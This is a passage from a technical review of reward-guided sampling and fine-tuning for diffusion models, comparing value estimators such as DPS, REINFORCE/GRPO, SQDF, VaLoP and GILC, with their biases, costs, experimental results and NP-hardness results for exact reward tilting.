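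VGG-Flow and Residual ∇-DB each train a small extra network to correct the bias in the denoised-mean gradient. A perfect correction would remove the bias, but the training mainly pushes the network to output zero on clean images, and Lee and colleagues found that its output stayed negligible at all noise levels. Removing the network saved time and left the trade-off between reward and diversity about the same. In one later test, VGG-Flow with the network stayed slightly closer to the base model at equal reward than the version without it, but used about twice the memory.

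### Deriving the common form

SQDF and REINFORCE lead to the common form in almost the same way. A stochastic sampler takes the step x_(t−1) = μ + σ_t ε. Its mean μ is a multiple of x_t plus Ω_t times the score, where the schedule fixes Ω_t. The means of the new model and the base model therefore differ by Ω_t(s_θ − s_base), and the KL divergence between their steps is

Ω_t² ‖s_θ − s_base‖² / (2σ_t²)

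SQDF comes from Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*. Leaving aside its extra components for now, its loss at each step is −r(m(x_(t−1))) plus β times this divergence, where m(x_(t−1)) is the denoised mean one step ahead. To differentiate the reward, SQDF holds ε fixed and lets the gradient G = ∇r(m(x_(t−1))) act on the mean of the step. For the purpose of training, the reward term is then −G·Ω_t s_θ. Completing the square gives

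(βΩ_t²/(2σ_t²)) ‖s_θ − (s_base + σ_t² G/(βΩ_t))‖² + constant

This is the common loss with g_t = σ_t² G/(βΩ_t) and C_2 = 0.

REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, multiplies the gradient of each step's log-probability by the reward of the finished image, giving r(x_0) ∇_θ log p_θ(x_(t−1) | x_t). It therefore doesn't need to differentiate the reward. For a Gaussian step, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is ε/σ_t. The rest of the derivation is the same as for SQDF, with G = r(x_0) ε/σ_t.

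Multiplying a reward by random noise can estimate a gradient because, for Gaussian ε, the average of f(ε)ε equals the average gradient of f (Stein's identity). If images tend to score higher when the noise pushes x_(t−1) to the right, the average of r(x_0)ε points to the right. PPO and GRPO multiply this estimate by the ratio of the new model's probability to the old model's. They keep that ratio very close to 1, and expanding it to first order gives the common loss with the second square included.

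Both derivations cover a single step, to x_(t−1). Even with exact values and short steps, the result matches ∇V_t/β only if σ_t² = Ω_t, which is the memoryless noise schedule. Flow-GRPO's noise has variance a²t/(1 − t) per unit of time, so the ratio σ_t²/Ω_t is 2a²/(2 + a²). With a = 1, the correction is two-thirds as strong as it should be. Lee and colleagues point out this factor for Adjoint Matching, but their general formula omits the condition σ_t² = Ω_t.

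REINFORCE's estimate is very noisy. At our one-pixel state x_t = −0.55, the expected reward has slope 1.44. For a step with σ_t = 0.1, the average of rε is about 0.14, but a single value has a standard deviation of about 1.26. It takes roughly 300 completions to bring the standard error to half the average. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the target unchanged but raises this number to about 21,000. Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, removes the effect of any such constant without extra computation.

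GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt. Since the target depends only on r/β, this multiplies the effective temperature by that standard deviation. The model therefore tilts more strongly toward high reward on prompts whose images all score about the same.

### What are gradient-free estimates unbiased for?

Lee and colleagues prove that the reward-times-noise estimate is unbiased if the sampler runs to a finished image. However, the theorem concerns the gradient of the expected reward under the optimal model, which differs from the gradient of the soft value. Training also doesn't sample from the optimal model.

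At our one-pixel state with β = 1, the exact gradient of the soft value is 3.03. With short steps, the estimates average to the following:

| Model that finishes the samples | Using the reward alone | Also subtracting future KL costs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Optimal model | 1.95 | 3.03 |

Training starts in the top row, where the estimate is unbiased for the gradient of the base model's expected reward. There, the first Jensen gap is absent, but the second remains in full. For models partway between the two rows, the reward-only estimate can be higher, up to 4.0 when +1 and −1 are equally likely. It can therefore equal 3.03 at some point during training, but it is 1.95 at the optimal model.

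The usual estimate omits the KL penalty for the remaining steps. In our example, this penalty shrinks as x_t moves toward +1, because reaching +1 from there takes less steering. The missing term accounts for the other 1.08. Using r instead of exp(r/β) isn't a problem in itself, because the optimal model already produces high-reward outcomes more often, by exactly the factor that the exponential would supply.

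The common loss includes a KL penalty through its pull toward s_base, but that penalty covers only the current step and leaves out how this step affects the KL penalties at later steps.

In the earlier example with next states L and R, the last step from R reaches +1 with probability 0.982 after training, so R has an expected reward of 3.93. Its soft value is 3.33 because it also subtracts the KL penalty for that step. A method that uses 3.93 instead of the soft value moves to R with probability 0.93 rather than 0.87, and ends at +1 with probability 0.91 rather than 0.86. The method therefore tilts too strongly even with unlimited data and a perfect network.

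The remedy is to subtract the future KL penalties from the reward before multiplying by the noise. Lee and colleagues prove that this gives the gradient of the soft value at the optimum, but they leave testing it to future work. They also don't prove that training converges, relying instead on earlier results for reinforcement learning algorithms.

### Which noise levels suit which estimate?

Estimates from the denoised mean are least reliable at high noise, so most of these methods reduce the guidance there. VGG-Flow multiplies its estimate by (1 − t)², so at t = 0.9 its target is only a hundredth of the estimated correction.

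Gradient-free estimates have the opposite weakness. According to Lee and colleagues, their variance is proportional to (σ_t/(βΩ_t))² divided by the number of completions. With Flow-GRPO's schedule and equal steps, the variance is 81 times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9.

That comparison assumes the rewards vary equally at every noise level, and it leaves out the size of the true gradient. For Gaussian data with unit variance and a linear reward, the true gradient is also nine times as large at t = 0.1, so the relative error is the same at both levels. The disadvantage at low noise should be greatest for rewards that depend on the image's layout, because the layout hardly changes by then.

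In a test on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, where the exact gradient is available, the one-step-ahead reward gradient was severely biased at high noise. The reward was linear, so there was no first Jensen gap and blur can't explain the bias. It must come from the second gap or from using a model other than the optimal one.

The same test showed that with few samples, looking only a few steps ahead can give a more accurate estimate than running to a finished image. The shorter lookahead makes the estimate more biased but less variable.

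### Redesigned methods

Lee and colleagues used this analysis to modify several existing methods. TempFlow-GRPO, one of the gradient-free methods, reduces variance by branching. At each step, it adds several noise vectors separately to the same noisy state and generates a complete image from each result. It normally uses six branches at every noise level.

For the aesthetic predictor on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the redesign kept the total number of branches the same but increased the number per step from four at the noisiest step to ten near the end. It skipped the last step, where clipping discarded most of the update, and changed the clipping rule to make the limit comparable across noise levels. The reward rose faster, and the KL divergence at a given reward was similar.

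For GenEval they did the reverse, because that test mostly measures whether the right objects are in the right places. They used six to ten branches at each of the four noisiest steps and none afterward. The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.97, which matches the published result of TempFlow-GRPO in an estimated fifth of the training time. They did not rerun TempFlow-GRPO, but read its progress off a published graph and estimated its time per step. The redesign also changed the weighting and clipping, so the saving does not come from branching alone. PickScore fell slightly, from 22.67 to 22.28.

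The redesigned versions of VGG-Flow and Residual ∇-DB use the reward gradient at the finished image instead of the gradient at the denoised mean. To save memory, they apply it directly to the noisy state without backpropagating through the sampler. They also give more weight to high noise levels. With HPSv2.1 as the reward, both methods improved much faster after these changes, while control runs with similar noise-level weighting but the old gradient improved less.

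Like FlowChef's, this new gradient is biased at high noise because it leaves out the Jacobian. Its advantage is that the reward model evaluates a real picture instead of a blurry average.

### SQDF and reward over-optimisation

SQDF takes its name from the soft Q-function, which here is simply the soft value at x_(t−1). Its estimate, the reward of a denoised mean, has both Jensen gaps. Kang and colleagues add three components to make it work better:

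- A discount multiplies the reward gradient by γ^(t−1), with γ below 1 and t counting steps from the clean end.
- A consistency model, which jumps to a clean image in one call, replaces the denoised mean.
- A replay buffer stores earlier images so that training can reuse them.

The discount also changes the target, because it has the same effect as raising the temperature at step t from β to β/γ^(t−1). For example, with γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the reward has 0.6% of its normal weight at the noisiest step. Even with exact values, SQDF would therefore leave the early steps close to those of the base model, and it would not sample from the tilted distribution.

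The consistency model follows the deterministic path to a single endpoint, so it has the same limits as the flow maps discussed earlier, although Kang and colleagues describe it as a better estimate of the posterior average.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned on the aesthetic predictor, and other scores were tracked as the reward rose. ReFL and DRaFT reached high aesthetic scores, but prompt alignment and diversity fell sharply. DDPO, an early PPO-based method, reached a lower aesthetic score and also lost diversity quickly. At the same reward, SQDF kept more prompt alignment and diversity than the other methods, and this mostly held when DRaFT and DDPO also had a KL penalty.

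A second experiment limited the number of queries to the true reward, so SQDF and SEIKO, a backpropagation method, trained on a learned approximation of that reward. All three methods in the table use a KL penalty.

| Method | Aesthetic (target) | ImageReward | Diversity (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SQDF | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

SQDF and SEIKO reached almost the same aesthetic score, but SEIKO's images no longer matched their prompts, so a KL penalty alone doesn't explain SQDF's advantage. The discount probably explains part of it. Without the discount, SQDF eventually reached a higher aesthetic score, but alignment and diversity dropped significantly. Early steps determine what a picture contains, and the aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so leaving those steps alone protects the content. The discount therefore helps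 by weakening the guidance, not by making the value more accurate.

Removing the consistency model lowered the aesthetic score from 7.87 to 7.10 and raised diversity from 0.58 to 0.62. Since diversity usually falls as the reward rises, this may only mean that training had progressed less.

### The linear weight of DiffusionNFT

DiffusionNFT only loosely fits the common loss. It generates images, scores them, adds fresh noise, then repeats ordinary denoising training with modified targets. The targets move toward images that scored above average for their prompt and away from those that scored below. Each image's weight A is its reward minus the prompt's average, divided by a constant times the standard deviation.

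For a given x_t, this regression changes the score on average by (a_t/s_t²) Cov(x_0, A | x_t), which, by the covariance identity from earlier, is the gradient of the expected value of A under the old model. Like REINFORCE, DiffusionNFT therefore estimates an expected-reward gradient without differentiating the reward. But it adds this gradient to s_old instead of s_base, so the base model does not appear in the target.

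Li, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-Based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, identify the problem that a single update solves. The weight is linear in the reward, and a linear weight is optimal when the penalty is the Pearson χ² divergence instead of the KL divergence. With r̄ for the average reward and γ now standing for the penalty's weight, the new distribution is

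p_old(x_0) (1 + (r(x_0) − r̄)/γ)

The three-image model from the first section shows how much this differs from an exponential tilt:

| Distribution | Reward-0 image | Reward-1 image | Reward-2 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Linear, γ = 1 | 0.801 | 0.170 | 0.029 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 |
| Linear, γ = 0.25 | 0.504 | 0.410 | 0.086 |
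| Exponential, β = 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 |

At γ = 0.1, the linear formula gives the reward-0 image a negative probability. The exact χ² solution instead gives probability zero to every image below a certain reward. Li and colleagues consider a group of G images with standardised rewards, where γ is k standard deviations. They show that the linear formula gives no negative probabilities, whatever the rewards, when G ≤ 1 + k². DiffusionNFT uses k = 5, for which the largest such group is 26 images, and G = 24.

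With k = 1, the linear formula broke this condition on 86.8% of training steps, and training collapsed. The exact solution prevented the collapse and, together with a better baseline to subtract from the weights, reached 0.983 on GenEval.

DiffusionNFT repeats its update many times, each time starting from a more recent model. Since 1 + x ≈ e^x for small x, the product of many small linear updates is close to an exponential weight, so the linear form of each update may matter less than it seems. But the combined tilt grows stronger with each update, so the length of training plays the role of β.

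Li and colleagues also tried keeping the pretrained model as a fixed starting point for every update. The training reward stalled below 0.25 when the updates were small, and rose above 0.96 before falling to zero when they were much larger.

### Training without a KL term

Users often run policy-gradient methods with β = 0. The estimate g_t then becomes infinite, but for REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO and SQDF, C_1 is proportional to β, so the product C_1 g_t stays finite. The reward part of the update keeps its form, and the pull toward s_base disappears.

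Without the KL penalty, training no longer targets the tilted distribution. *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (Ou, Si and colleagues, 2026) shows that policy gradients then only maximise the expected reward. In the one-pixel model, training would continue until every output was +1, whereas the tilted distribution at β = 1 still gives −1 a probability of about 2%. Clipping and the second square only slow this down, so the result depends on when training stops.

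Ou and colleagues propose a loss that minimises the variance of log(p_base exp(r/β)/p_θ), which is zero only when the model p_θ matches the tilted distribution. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it raised HPSv2 from 0.237 to 0.282, compared with 0.268 for GRPO. Diversity fell from 0.44 to 0.29 with the new loss and to 0.32 with GRPO. Diversity should fall somewhat, because the tilted distribution is usually narrower than the base distribution. Without samples from the exact target, these scores can't show whether either model lost more diversity than matching the target requires.

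## Does lower estimator bias lead to better samples?

The soft value gives the exact sampling step, but the least biased estimate of it does not necessarily give the best samples, because variance, computation and errors in the base model also matter in practice. The table compares the main estimators. As before, K is the number of completions and c² is the relative variance of exp(r/β) among the outputs that a noisy state could lead to.

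| Estimator | Quantity it estimates | Bias relative to the soft value | Variance | Cost per sampling step | Needs reward gradients? | Least reliable at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised mean (DPS) | Reward of the average output | Both Jensen gaps | None | One reward call; guidance adds a backward pass through reward model, decoder and denoiser | Only for guidance | High noise |
| Sampled completions | Soft value | About −βc²/(2K) for large K | About β²c²/K for large K | K completions and K reward calls | No | High noise, low β |
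| Flow-map endpoint | Reward of one output | Ignores all other outcomes | None | One flow-map call and one reward call; guidance adds a backward pass | Only for guidance | High noise |
| Learned value model | Expected reward in the training data | Second Jensen gap, data mismatch, fitting error | None after training | One call; guidance adds a backward pass through the value model | No | High noise |
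| Reward times noise (REINFORCE, GRPO) | Gradient of the current model's expected reward | Omits future KL costs | High | None after fine-tuning | No | Low noise |

Only estimates from sampled completions converge to the soft value, and they usually take the most computation. DPS and learned value models take less, but both perform poorly at high noise.

### Reading the value at a lower noise level

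Kim's method, VaLoP, tries to reduce this high-noise error by evaluating a value model at a state that the sampler would reach slightly later. For images it uses the value models of StitchVM. Each step goes as follows:

1. Choose a lower noise level s, normally 0.6t, and take one deterministic step to it: x_s = (s/t) x_t + (1 − s/t) m, where m is the denoised mean.
2. Compute the value model's gradient g_s at x_s.
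3. Convert it into a gradient at x_t. Moving x_t changes x_s directly and also through m, so the chain rule gives g = (s/t) g_s + (1 − s/t) D_tᵀ g_s, where D_t is the Jacobian of the denoised mean.
4. Rescale g to the length of the value model's own gradient at x_t, multiply it by a tuned strength, and add it to the ordinary sampling step.

With s = t, only the first term of g remains, giving ordinary learned-value guidance. With s = 0, the lookahead state is the denoised mean and only the second term remains. This is DPS if the value model equals the reward on clean images.

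A smaller s means lower noise, where a mismatch between the value model's training data and the generator matters less. But a single deterministic step to s ignores the other states that the base model could have moved to, and this error grows from zero at s = t to the full DPS error at s = 0.

The one-pixel model shows how large the second error can be. At x_t = −0.55 and t = 0.5, the gradient of the expected reward is 1.44. A deterministic step to s = 0.3 lands at −0.65, where +1 has a posterior probability of about 0.00004. Even with a perfect value model, the converted gradient is only 0.002. The rescaling in step 4 masks this difference because it takes the gradient's direction from the lookahead state but its length from x_t.

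### Does the lookahead reduce the error?

Kim compared each method with the exact target in the two-dimensional mixture described earlier. At high noise, the value model was far more accurate at the lookahead state than at x_t. That accuracy comparison excludes the error of the deterministic step, but the finished samples reflect this error, and VaLoP's samples were the closest to the target. Kim tried several strengths for every method and compared the best results.

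The exact gradient is unknown for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so Kim measured how much a guided step improves the samples. For 16 noisy states in each of four noise ranges, Kim moved the state slightly along the estimated gradient and measured the change in the average HPSv2 score of eight completions. Steps from both StitchVM and DPS raised the score less than half as much at high noise as at low noise. VaLoP's steps matched StitchVM's at low noise and raised the score the most at intermediate noise.

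Comparing methods at the same noise level is more informative than comparing gains across noise levels, because a smaller gain at high noise doesn't by itself show a worse estimate. In the Gaussian example from the previous section, even the exact gradient is nine times smaller at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.1.

Kim also varied the lookahead ratio s/t, using 200 prompts and one seed. Every row uses the same strength and step-length rule, so the table mostly compares directions.

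| s/t | HPSv2 (target) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.287 | 22.69 | 0.995 |
| 1 (learned value) | 0.358 | 23.28 | 1.322 |
| 0.8 | 0.385 | 23.79 | 1.386 |
| 0.6 | 0.382 | 23.79 | 1.339 |
| 0.4 | 0.369 | 23.60 | 1.267 |
| 0.2 | 0.359 | 23.41 | 1.217 |
| 0 (DPS form) | 0.352 | 23.30 | 1.193 |

The best results lie between the two ends, as the error analysis predicts. This is good evidence that accuracy matters, although the last row is not exactly DPS because it uses the value model on a clean latent instead of the original reward model. Most of the gain comes from the conversion in step 3. Using g_s without that conversion scored 0.365.

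### Results and costs

VaLoP needs a backward pass through the generator to compute the D_tᵀ g_s term. A faster version, VaLoP-Fast, replaces this pass with a network trained to predict the correction. The network has 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, depending on the generator, and is initialized from copies of the generator's layers. Kim trained it with HPSv2 and reused it for the other rewards, because the reward affects the correction only through g_s.

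The main comparison used 200 prompts and three seeds. Each row shows the score that the methods were trying to raise.

| Model and reward | Unguided | DPS | StitchVM | VaLoP | VaLoP-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | 0.286 | 0.361 | 0.366 | 0.382 | 0.387 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, aesthetic | 5.35 | 5.88 | 5.97 | 6.17 | 6.04 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, CLIP | 28.80 | 34.27 | 34.42 | 35.98 | 35.03 |
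| SD 3.5 Large, HPSv2 | 0.294 | 0.349 | 0.360 | 0.371 | 0.368 |
| SD 3.5 Large, aesthetic | 5.46 | 5.84 | 5.81 | 5.99 | 6.14 |
| SD 3.5 Large, CLIP | 28.61 | 32.13 | 32.43 | 33.69 | 33.65 |
| FLUX.1-dev, HPSv2 | 0.298 | 0.320 | 0.314 | 0.328 | 0.333 |
| FLUX.1-dev, aesthetic | 5.73 | 5.82 | 5.89 | 6.00 | 5.93 |
| FLUX.1-dev, CLIP | 27.71 | 29.28 | 29.55 | 30.79 | 30.37 |

Both versions of VaLoP beat DPS and StitchVM in every row, but neither of those two consistently beats the other. When optimising HPSv2 on the Medium model, StitchVM's GenEval score fell from 0.694 to 0.647, while VaLoP's rose to 0.726.

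These are the costs per 1024 × 1024 image on one H100 GPU:

| Method | SD 3.5 Medium | SD 3.5 Large | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 54.5 s, 43.9 GB | 83.5 s, 66.6 GB | 43.6 s, 41.7 GB |
| StitchVM | 17.8 s, 18.9 GB | 36.8 s, 34.9 GB | 9.9 s, 32.2 GB |
| VaLoP | 30.4 s, 24.6 GB | 61.6 s, 52.2 GB | 28.6 s, 33.8 GB |
| VaLoP-Fast | 15.4 s, 18.6 GB | 31.1 s, 34.7 GB | 8.6 s, 31.0 GB |

Here StitchVM runs in Kim's optimised code, which is faster than the official version. The times exclude training, which for VaLoP-Fast took four to eight GPU-hours per generator, plus about half a day per reward to fit the step length.

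Kim also tested the methods on robot policies, where a critic guides the actions and the robot's success rate is a separate measure of quality. On the LIBERO tasks, the unguided policy succeeded 61.4% of the time, VaLoP 66.3% and VaLoP-Fast 67.0%. QGF, which replaces the denoiser's Jacobian with the identity, reached 65.7%. QDPS, the robot version of DPS, keeps the Jacobian and reached 65.3%. On the RoboCasa tasks, QGF was again slightly ahead of QDPS (47.1% against 45.7%).

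For a linear critic, QDPS would give the exact gradient of the expected reward and QGF would not, yet the extra accuracy brought no visible benefit. However, the guided methods differ too little to rank firmly. Each LIBERO success rate has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and Kim chose each method's guidance strength using the same success rates reported in the paper.

### Value estimates for DNA sequences

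In *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured value errors on a model that generates DNA. The model starts with every position masked and reveals the letters gradually. At each step, its network predicts a probability for each letter at each masked position.

The denoised-mean estimate feeds these probabilities into the reward model as if they were a sequence. The new method, GILC, draws several complete sequences from the probabilities and averages their rewards. Dou and colleagues compared both estimates with averages over full completions. The denoised-mean estimate had a large bias even near the end of sampling, while GILC's error was much smaller and kept falling as the number of sequences rose from 5 to 50.

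This supports sampling real outputs instead of scoring an average, but the test used the expected reward as its reference, so it did not measure the second Jensen gap. Dou and colleagues justify the expected reward by its numerical stability when β is small, but that is also when it can differ most from the soft value.

GILC also has a bias that extra samples can't remove, because it draws each position independently. Suppose the only possible endings are AA and TT, both equally likely, and matching letters earn a reward of 4 while mismatched letters earn 0. The true expected reward is 4, but independent draws match only half the time, so the estimate approaches 2 as the number of samples grows.

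For guidance, GILC changes the network's predicted log-probabilities directly and leaves out the network's Jacobian. Dou and colleagues found that the Jacobian stretched some directions 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as others, which made the full gradient unstable. Guidance without the Jacobian reached higher rewards faster. The full gradient is also approximate, because it treats a change from one letter to another as a small continuous move.

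| Method | Predicted activity | Sequences passing a separate accessibility test | Denoiser calls per step | Reward calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.17 | 1.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Best-of-N | 3.73 | 35.8% | 20 | 20 |
| Particle resampling | 4.15 | 39.9% | 20 | 20 |
| SVDD | 4.84 | 51.9% | 20 | 20 |
| GILC, no reward gradient | 5.21 | 84.0% | 1 | 20 |
| GILC, with reward gradient | 7.04 | 95.2% | 1 | 5 |

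GILC does better with far fewer network calls. The compared methods differ in both the value estimate and how the sampler uses it, so better value estimates may account for only part of the gain.

### How much does variance matter?

*VGAS* (Kim, 2026) reduces the variance of GILC's gradient without changing its average. GILC draws each letter by adding random noise to the log-probabilities and picking the letter with the highest total. Many different noise values lead to the same letter but give different gradients, so VGAS averages the gradient over several noise values that produce the letter drawn. This can't increase the variance and needs no extra denoiser calls.

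The table adds one component at a time.

| Method | DNA activity | Protein stability |
|---|---|---|
| GILC with reward gradient | 6.21 | 0.64 |
| Plus variance reduction | 6.35 | 0.70 |
| Plus particle resampling | 6.84 | 0.85 |
| Plus adaptive resampling temperature | 7.33 | 1.29 |

At each step, the adaptive temperature divides the changes in estimated value by their standard deviation across particles, so resampling stays about equally selective throughout.

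Variance reduction helped, but resampling and its temperature accounted for most of the improvement. The resampling step valued each particle by the reward of the sequence formed by taking the most probable letter at every position, which is a crude and biased estimate. A biased estimate can therefore be useful for choosing among particles. The gains required 20 particles, and VGAS's final sequences were less diverse.

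The GILC scores in this table are also lower than the original ones. For DNA, the difference is 0.83, about six times the gain from variance reduction, so differences in implementation can evidently affect scores more than differences between estimators.

VGAS also changes the target distribution. It uses the reward in both the guided proposals and the resampling weights, and omits the factor that would correct for this. With a fixed resampling temperature α, the samples converge to q(x_0) exp(r(x_0)/α), where q is the distribution of the guided model. Since q already favours high rewards, this tilts the base model more strongly than α alone would. With the adaptive temperature, the value changes no longer cancel along a run, so the weights also depend on the path.

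### Errors that a better estimate does not remove

Tuning the guidance strength can hide an estimator's bias. If an estimate is too large by the same factor everywhere, a lower strength corrects it. Tuning therefore leaves only errors in direction and errors in size that vary between states. It can also change which of two methods scores higher. On the Medium model with HPSv2, VaLoP-Fast beat VaLoP by 0.387 to 0.382, but it used a strength of 450 against VaLoP's 300. At 300, VaLoP-Fast scored 0.378.

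Tuning does not explain VaLoP's lead over StitchVM, though. In a test at 512 × 512 resolution, StitchVM's HPSv2 score stopped rising at 0.417, and VaLoP already scored 0.428 at the lowest strength Kim tried.

Large sampling steps also cause error, even when the gradient is exact. In the one-pixel example, the tilted denoised mean at x_t = −0.55 is 0.72, so a sampler that jumps from there straight to clean data outputs 0.72, a pixel value that never occurs. With an intermediate stop at t = 0.25, it ends within 0.01 of +1. *GLASS Flows* showed in tests on FLUX that such numerical errors also worsen results at scale.

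Classifier-free guidance also breaks the theory. VaLoP's chain rule requires the Jacobian of the sampler's actual step, which uses a guidance scale of 4.5. That Jacobian gave an HPSv2 score of 0.368, while Kim got 0.382 by computing the Jacobian as if the scale were 2 at high noise and 1 afterward. The Jacobian is also asymmetric, unlike that of a true posterior mean, and using it in place of its transpose lowered the score to 0.368 as well. Here, the formulas for an exact denoiser are useful for choosing the form of the correction, but not its best size.

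More accurate estimation can even make outputs worse if the reward is flawed. Suppose that the reward-2 image in the three-image example has a high score because of a mistake in the reward model. At β = 0.25, exact sampling produces this image 84% of the time. A less accurate sampler that chooses among four base-model images would produce it at most 4% of the time, because only 4% of batches would contain it.

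The image experiments don't clearly show that lower estimator bias leads to better samples. When VaLoP optimised CLIP on the Medium model, the HPSv2 score fell from 0.286 to 0.266 and the aesthetic score fell from 5.35 to 5.00. But StitchVM lowered both scores further and raised the CLIP score less. In this comparison, VaLoP, the better estimator, exploited the reward model less relative to how much it raised the reward.

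### Why reward scores cannot measure closeness to the target

The tilted distribution balances reward against closeness to the base model, so a sampler that doesn't match it can achieve a higher average reward than exact sampling would. One-completion guidance does this in Dandapanthula and Boffi's Gaussian example.

Dou and colleagues report protein design results for DRAKES, a fine-tuning method for discrete diffusion models. With its KL penalty, the average predicted stability was 1.095, and 91.8% of the proteins folded close to the intended shape. Without the penalty, average predicted stability was slightly higher, at 1.108, but only 34.1% of the proteins folded close to that shape.

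A fairer comparison fixes the average reward. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) shows that, among all distributions that reach a given average reward, the tilted one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. The identity for the objective from the first section also gives the exact excess. If q has the same average reward as the tilted distribution, then

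KL(q || p) = KL(p_tilt || p) + KL(q || p_tilt)

If two samplers have the same average reward, the one closer to the base model is also closer to the target. For example, the three-image model at β = 1 has an average reward of 0.32 and a divergence from the base model of 0.12. A sampler that produced the reward-2 image 16% of the time and the reward-0 image otherwise would have the same average reward, but its divergence would be 0.39.

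The divergence between distributions of finished images is hard to compute. For guided stochastic samplers, it is at most the divergence between distributions of whole sampling paths, which can be calculated from the size of the guidance at each step. Researchers often compare image models using other reward models instead. Those scores can reveal obvious damage, but they don't measure how far the samples are from the target distribution.

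### When is exact tilting computationally hard?

An accurate estimate can be infeasible even with a perfect base model and a perfect reward. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, prove this for rewards of the form −(w·x_0)², up to a constant factor. This is the reward for an inverse problem with a single linear measurement, the kind of task DPS was designed for.

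The proof uses the partition problem, which is to decide whether d whole numbers can be made to add up to zero by putting a plus or minus sign in front of each. For 1, 2 and 3 the answer is yes, because 1 + 2 − 3 = 0. The problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

Moitra and colleagues turn the partition problem into a sampling problem:

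1. The base model has d independent pixels, each −1 or +1 with equal probability. It is the one-pixel model repeated d times, so its exact score is easy to compute at every noise level.
2. The vector w contains the given numbers, so w·x_0 is their sum with the signs in x_0.
3. The reward is −(d + 5)(w·x_0)², with β = 1. Any choice of signs that gives zero has reward 0. The sum is a whole number, so every other choice has a reward of −(d + 5) or lower.
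4. There are at most 2^d wrong choices, each with a weight of at most e^(−d−5). If a solution exists, the tilted distribution therefore puts more than 99% of its probability on solutions.

A fast sampler for the tilted distribution would find a solution almost immediately. The argument also covers approximate samplers whose output distribution is within Wasserstein distance 1/4 of the target. This distance measures how far one has to move samples to turn one distribution into the other. The conclusion assumes, as most computer scientists believe, that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems.

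The result applies to every method in the table at the start of this section, and to fine-tuning if we count training time. Adding ∇V_t/β to the base score gives the exact score of the target, and fast samplers exist for distributions with known scores. An algorithm that computed ∇V_t quickly for every base model and every such reward would therefore solve the partition problem.

The theorem rules out a method that works on all such problems in a time that depends only on the dimension and the size of the data. The hard cases need extremely large numbers in w, which correspond to an extremely precise measurement or a very low temperature. Moitra and colleagues don't rule out methods whose running time also grows with the size of the reward, although they consider a fast one unlikely. The theorem also doesn't show that any particular combination of image model and preference reward is hard.

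Linear rewards are easy. For r(x_0) = w·x_0, their formula for the tilted score, combined with Tweedie's formula, gives

E_tilted[x_0 | x_t] = the ordinary denoised mean at x_t + s_t² w/(a_t β)

So the sampler only has to shift the noisy state before calling the denoiser. In the one-pixel example with the reward 2(x + 1), the shift moves x_t from −0.55 to 0.45, where the ordinary denoised mean is 0.72. That value is exactly the tilted denoised mean, and the sampler gets it with one forward pass and no gradients. DPS needs a backward pass for the same reward and is still inexact. But at high noise, the shift can be very large and move the state far from those the network was trained on.

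*The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) builds on the linear case to handle convex rewards, which curve upward, that depend on only k linear features of the output. Its algorithm replaces exp(r/β) with an upper bound, a sum of exponentials of linear functions. It then samples from the resulting mixture of linear tilts and corrects the difference by rejection. The number of linear functions is at most (1 + 4LR)^k, where L is the steepest slope of r/β and R limits the size of the features. With LR = 10, this bound is 41 for one feature and about 116 million for five. Preference models based on neural networks are generally not convex, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

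The hard reward −(w·x_0)² becomes easy if the penalty is on Wasserstein distance instead of KL divergence. The best sampler draws an output from the base model and moves it to a nearby point with a higher reward. But this solves a different problem. In one example, the base model has two equal clusters, around −2 and +2, and the reward peaks at +2. The KL tilt leaves about 11% of the samples in the left cluster. The Wasserstein solution moves that whole cluster to around 0, where the base model rarely produces samples.

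All these results assume exact scores at every noise level. Moitra and colleagues say the effect of score errors on reward alignment is largely an open question.
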